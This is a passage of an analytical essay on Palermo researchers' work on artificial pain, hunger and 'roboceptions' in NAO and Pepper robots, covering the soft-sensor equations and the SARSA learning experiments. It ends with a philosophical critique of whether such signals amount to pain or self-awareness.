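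This is in slight tension with the BICA papers, in which the robot has an emotional state of its own. The two positions are compatible, since something can be useful without being essential, and an "emotional state" in a program may be no more than a stored value that influences behaviour. A robot that only detected emotions, with no state of its own, might speak softly while a sad face was in view and return to normal as soon as the person turned away. If it also had a state that faded slowly, it would go on speaking softly for a while. That would be a good reason to include the state, and the robot would not need to feel sad.

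Detecting emotion is also difficult, because a camera records expressions and people can smile out of politeness. The chapter cites the Facial Action Coding System, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's method for describing a face by its visible muscle movements. It also cites Ekman's 1994 defence of universal facial expressions against the psychologist James Russell. If Ekman is right, a robot could learn to read faces in one country and use much of that skill in another. On Russell's view, the robot would need to know more about the person and the situation, because it might describe the muscles correctly and still infer the wrong emotion.

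## Artificial pain and adaptation to the body

The introspection system could tell a person that a motor was overheating, but this information did not change how the robot moved. In 2017, Infantino and Umberto Maniscalco began to publish work on bodily signals that would affect its behaviour. In *An Artificial Pain Model for a Humanoid Robot*, Maniscalco and Infantino (2017) set out to give a humanoid "the sense of pain". They reasoned that pain protects the body, so a robot that sensed it could protect itself and would also behave more realistically. Either aim can be met without the other; a fuse, for example, protects a circuit without showing discomfort.

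In the same year, Gaglio, Maniscalco and colleagues added pleasure in *Artificial Pleasure and Pain Antagonism Mechanism in a Social Robot*. They aimed to write a set of Python programs that would run together on a NAO robot and register joint pain, stress, noise and the presence of people. A caress on the head would register as pleasure. In *Robot Inner Perception Capability Through a Soft Somatosensory System* (2018), Maniscalco, Pilato and colleagues later suggested that a reassuring environment could keep a robot at its task despite a painful signal, much as a child copes better with an injection when a parent is there.

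The group also tried bodily signals on a Pepper robot in a real office. *Robot Navigation Based on an Artificial Somatosensorial System* (Infantino and Maniscalco, 2017) describes preliminary experiments in which Pepper moved around looking for people to engage. A "global wellness function" guided its movements, and the robot marked places on its map as good or bad for it. It could still enter a bad place, but only if something positive offset its "reluctance". For instance, if people had often blocked its way in a corridor, it might go back there only to reach someone.

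### How a soft sensor produces pain

All these signals come from soft sensors, programs that calculate something no single physical sensor measures. Maniscalco had earlier worked on soft sensors for monitoring the air, whose estimates an engineer can check against a laboratory instrument. No instrument can check an estimate of a robot's pain, so the formula defines the pain as well as calculating it, although Maniscalco and Infantino (2019) write of measuring sensations in *Soft Sensors to Measure Somatic Sensations and Emotions of a Humanoid Robot*. Trifirò, Augello and colleagues (2020) explain in *How are you?* that the group calls the results "roboceptions" to stress how much they differ from human sensations.

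*Roboception and adaptation in a cognitive robot*, a 2023 paper by Augello and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The NAO robot supplies the current and temperature of 25 actuators, along with readings from its battery, feet, touch sensors and other parts. Each soft sensor converts some of these readings into a number between 0 and 1.

Two controls can change the result. When inhibition, I, is set to 1, it blocks the readings before they reach the calculation. Modulation, M, scales the output, so a value of 0.5 halves it. Augello and colleagues compare these controls to substances, produced by the body or taken by a person, that alter human perception. A runner may not notice a sprained ankle until after the race, and a robot could likewise disregard one kind of signal during an important task. The designers can also use different settings to give two robots different "characters", so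 that they react differently to the same strain.

The pain signal depends on motor current. A NAO motor normally runs below 80 per cent of its maximum current, but the current rises when something obstructs the movement. The signal follows two equations:

P(t) = M(1 − I)(1 − e^(−t/τ)) when C > Cp

P(t) = M(1 − I)e^(−t/τ) when C ≤ Cp

Here C is the current, Cp is a threshold, t is the time since the current crossed that threshold, and τ determines how quickly the signal responds. The designers set Cp by experiment at a level that could damage the hardware if it lasted. They took these curves from a capacitor, an electrical component that charges quickly at first and then levels off, because in their account pain begins only above a certain intensity, then grows exponentially and saturates.

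With M = 1 and I = 0, the signal above the threshold is 1 − e^(−t/τ). Augello and colleagues label the robot "Normal" below 0.3, "Tired" from 0.3 and "Aching" from 0.8. The signal reaches 0.3 when t = −τ ln 0.7, or about 0.36τ, and 0.8 when t = −τ ln 0.2, or about 1.6τ. If τ were five seconds, a robot with a trapped arm would become Tired after 1.8 seconds and Aching after eight.

In these equations, the strength of the pain depends on how long the current has been too high, and a current just above the threshold produces the same signal as one far above it. The second equation also starts from 1, so if the current dropped when the signal was only 0.3, the signal would jump to its maximum before fading. A real capacitor discharges from whatever charge it holds, and the software presumably does the same.

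### Hunger and the choice of a working mode

A second soft sensor, for energy, compares the current that the battery is supplying, Cu, with its remaining charge, Ch:

E = M(1 − I)(2/π) arctan[(Cu/Ch)(Chmax/Cumax)]

Dividing each quantity by its maximum puts the quantities on the same scale, and the factor 2/π keeps the result between 0 and 1. The signal rises as the battery empties or the robot draws more current, so it behaves like hunger.

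The signal rises as the battery drains, but the table that converts it into states treats high values as a good charge. The states are "Normal" from 100 down to 75 per cent, "Hungry" down to 40, "Starved" down to 15 and "Out of Charge" below that. When the robot draws half its maximum current, the formula gives 0.30 for a full battery, which falls in the Starved range, and 0.87 for a battery at a tenth of its charge, which falls in the Normal range. The designers probably had remaining energy in mind when they wrote the table. The mistake should not affect their learning experiment, because there the robot moves between states with fixed probabilities.

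In that experiment, the program has to choose between three working modes. In Full mode, the robot carries out the task as planned. In Economy mode, it moves more slowly and uses fewer movements, and in Recharge mode it stops to charge its battery. The program learns by SARSA, a reinforcement learning method that takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It keeps a value, Q, for each mode in each state, which estimates the reward to expect from choosing that mode now and continuing as usual afterwards. The standard update, as given in a MathWorks demonstration, is:

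Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this equation, s and a are the present state and action, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Augello and colleagues set the learning rate, α, to 0.5 and the discount on future rewards, γ, to 0.7. For example, suppose a Normal robot works in Full mode, which has a current value of 100, and earns a reward of 124. It then becomes Hungry and chooses Economy, which has a current value of 10. The target value for Full mode is 124 + 0.7 × 10 = 131, and because α is 0.5, the program raises the current value halfway to the target, to 115.5. The program usually picks the mode with the highest value, but a setting of 0.2 makes it sometimes try a random one.

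The equation in the 2023 paper differs slightly, multiplying the whole difference between the two Q values by γ. The Q values would then settle where Q(s, a) = r/γ + Q(s′, a′), and later rewards would count in full. The paper describes γ as setting the balance between short-term and long-term reward, which it would not do in this equation, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced bracket.

The rewards come from the Poisson function, which normally gives the probability of n events when the average number is λ:

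P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ)/n!

The designers wanted only its shape, a hump that they could move by changing one number. They took its value at n = 2 for Full, n = 4 for Economy and n = 8 for Recharge, multiplied each by 1,000 and subtracted 100. For the Normal state, they set λ to 3:

Full: 1,000 × 0.224 − 100 = 124

Economy: 1,000 × 0.168 − 100 = 68

Recharge: 1,000 × 0.008 − 100 = −92

Raising λ to 5 in Hungry mode and 7 in Starved mode shifts the peak towards recharging. Running out of charge carries a penalty of 200 in every mode.

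The team then added a cognitive urge, in the sense of the Psi model, to represent a high-priority task. The urge lowers λ to 1, 2 and 3 for the three states, which raises the reward for full effort when the robot is Hungry or Starved. A Starved robot with an urge receives the same rewards as a Normal robot without one. The table shows the average learned values and their standard deviations over 1,000 rounds of training.

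| State | Urge | Full | Economy | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 197.7 ± 47.2 | 150.4 ± 34.0 | 41.8 ± 17.9 |
| Hungry | No | −4.3 ± 66.3 | 6.3 ± 69.3 | 81.5 ± 30.5 |
| Starved | No | −120.7 ± 64.8 | −18.3 ± 83.5 | 171.5 ± 26.1 |
| Normal | Yes | 141.9 ± 54.3 | −29.4 ± 42.9 | −23.8 ± 29.6 |
| Hungry | Yes | 42.7 ± 99.4 | −48.7 ± 57.9 | −46.2 ± 33.3 |
| Starved | Yes | −133.8 ± 52.8 | −96.8 ± 50.7 | −19.4 ± 42.2 |

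Without an urge, the values are highest for full effort when the robot is Normal and for recharging when it is Hungry or Starved. For a Hungry robot, recharging has a value of 81.5 and Economy 6.3, although Augello and colleagues name Economy first when they describe the result. Economy brings a Hungry robot the larger immediate reward, 75 against −35 for recharging.

With an urge, a Hungry robot does best on average by working at full effort, which has an average value of 42.7, compared with −46.2 for recharging. The spread of 99.4 is more than twice the average for full effort, so the value varied widely during training. The designers' changes to the rewards largely explain why the program stopped favouring recharging. For a Hungry robot, the urge raised the immediate reward for full effort from −18 to 170 and cut the reward for recharging from −35 to −99.

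A Starved robot with an urge gains 124 immediately from full effort and loses 92 by recharging, yet recharging has the best learned value. This is probably because full effort gives a Starved robot a 60 per cent chance of running out of charge at the next step. In this case, the program has learned to choose an action with a lower immediate reward, which keeps the robot from working until its charge runs out.

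### A dance that spares the motors

A second experiment uses the pain signal with the dancing NAO. This time the program chooses from movements grouped into 20 clusters by how much current they use. It has three modes: one favours demanding movements, one mixes demanding and less demanding movements, and one, called Relaxing, favours movements that need medium or low current. Each movement has a reward for its beauty, and a teacher can add a reward for the whole dance.

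Every training episode starts with the robot in the Normal state and the demanding mode. If the robot stays in the Aching state for ten seconds, the program stops the dance and receives a reward of −100. Early episodes were short because the robot kept reaching this limit. Later episodes lasted longer as the program learned to change modes, and rewards dipped before rising again.

After 1,000 episodes, the Relaxing mode had the highest average value in all three states. For an Aching robot, it averaged −3.1, compared with −7.4 for each of the other modes, with spreads of nearly 4. For a Normal robot, its average was only slightly higher, at 1.49 compared with 1.41 for the mixed mode and 1.40 for the demanding one, with spreads of about 0.25.

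This result is weaker evidence of adaptation than it may seem. If relaxing movements are best in every state, a program could choose them every time without using the pain signal. The signal helped produce the penalties during training, but the best policy does not depend on it afterwards. A better test would make demanding movements worth much more to a rested robot, so that the program had to use the signal to determine when to stop them. It would also compare the learned policy with a simple rule, such as switching to relaxing movements whenever the signal passed 0.3. Augello and colleagues suggest that an audience might perceive the robot's condition through its dance, but they did not test this with viewers.

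It is also unclear how much of this happened on a real robot. The paper plots the current that different clusters use, but the designers set the probabilities of moving between energy states in advance, and transition tables also choose the dance movements. Augello and colleagues never state that they trained the system on a physical NAO. An earlier paper by Augello, Gaglio and colleagues (2020), *An Artificial Soft Somatosensory System for a Cognitive Robot*, names a NAO performing tasks as its test-bench, but the 2023 results read more like a simulation based on the robot. The Pepper trial, though preliminary, is a clearer case of a machine moving through a real place under the influence of its bodily signals.

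### From bodily signals to self-awareness

Augello and colleagues say that they use roboceptions for "a better self-awareness approach". They do not set out the argument in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. A robot's sensors can establish the state of its own body.
2. Soft sensors can turn those readings into a signal that works like pain.
3. The robot can use the signal to choose its actions.
4. Pain is one of the most important parts of self-awareness.
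5. So a robot with such signals has better self-awareness.

The claim about sensors is sound, at least for quantities such as current and temperature. The claim about choosing actions has some support from the energy experiment, where the best mode changes with the robot's state. Roboceptions are supposed to guide what the whole robot does, which is an advance on the introspection system. The group also sees this as the difference from predictive maintenance, in which engineers use similar sensor data to forecast when an industrial machine will fail, so that they can keep a component working.

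The link between pain and self-awareness is more doubtful. Two of the studies that Augello and colleagues cite for it concern people with chronic pain. One of them, a trial with fibromyalgia patients, used greater awareness of emotions to reduce pain. People can ease their pain by becoming more self-aware, but this does not imply that having pain makes a creature self-aware, since the patients could already think about themselves before the trial.

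*Could a robot feel pain?* distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to a harmful stimulus, and holds that the experience of pain implies an ability to suffer. A person's hand can pull back from a hot pan before the person feels anything. The Palermo signal does more than trigger a reflex, since it also affects learning, but learning to avoid a stimulus does not show whether the robot feels pain.

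Augello and colleagues do not claim that artificial pain involves any real sensation. They report the view of Pentti Haikonen, who wrote the 2012 book *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*, that a designer can reproduce the functions of pain without producing the feeling. Haikonen also asks how the inner workings of a brain or machine can appear to it as subjective experience. *Appearances can be deceiving*, a critical notice of the book, argues that he fails to answer this question and that it is the wrong one to ask.

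If self-awareness means having and using information about one's own body, the argument largely succeeds without mentioning pain, since a signal labelled "motor strain" would work just as well. If self-awareness includes feeling, the argument also requires the premise that anything that functions as pain feels like pain. Haikonen's view, as the paper reports it, contradicts that premise.

### The intermediate level fallacy

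Antonio Chella, Infantino's early collaborator, has criticised this kind of premise. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) argue that most theories of robot consciousness make the same mistake. Theorists first propose something between ordinary physics and experience, such as information, bodily interaction or a central workspace that shares data across the system. They then define consciousness so weakly that it seems to be little more than this intermediate thing, without explaining why the intermediate thing should produce experience.

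They criticize the field as a whole and do not use roboception as an example, but their criticism is easy to apply to it. The soft-sensor signal would be the intermediate level, and "self-awareness" would be watered down if it came to mean monitoring one's own motors. They also complain that supporters of embodiment, the idea that a mind depends on having a body, never define what makes an object a body. A washing machine takes things in, processes them, expels them and uses energy, so it might qualify. If it also slowed down when its motor strained, it would have something close to a roboception, but few people would think it had feelings.

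Manzotti and Chella also object that functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, gives the same description of a conscious system and an unconscious one. They still leave open the possibility that robots designed on functionalist lines could be conscious. A robot is a physical object whatever its designer believes, so it might have experience for reasons that the designer's theory misses.

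A functionalist could reply that the criticism is circular. On the functionalist account that van Rysewyk (2013) discusses, a robot's state is pain because of its functional role, meaning its causes and effects, including its effects on behaviour and other states. If this is correct, asking why the right function produces pain is like asking why unmarried men are bachelors. Van Rysewyk also identifies the state that plays this role with a particular state of the robot's circuits, which partly answers the complaint that functionalists ignore what a system is made of.

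This reply is consistent, but it depends on a definition that its opponents reject. Anyone who thinks that pain is essentially a feeling will see the reply as the watering down that Manzotti and Chella describe. Their own alternative also has difficulties. They propose that the experience of a yellow banana is the banana itself, as it interacts with a body, so there is no need to look for anything yellow inside the head. It is harder to say what object a headache would be. One could also ask them their own question, which is why an object should become an experience when a body interacts with it.

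Even a committed functionalist need not accept that the Palermo robot is in pain, because the signal may not play enough of pain's role. It responds to possible damage, an urge can override the hunger signal in some states, and the sensors that measure current could show which joint is affected. But a slight excess of current produces as strong a pain signal as a severe one, and the dance program can follow its best policy without the signal. An injured dog guards its leg, loses interest in food, licks the wound and may snap at someone who touches it. A functionalist who counts all of this as part of pain's role would want to see much more of it in a robot.
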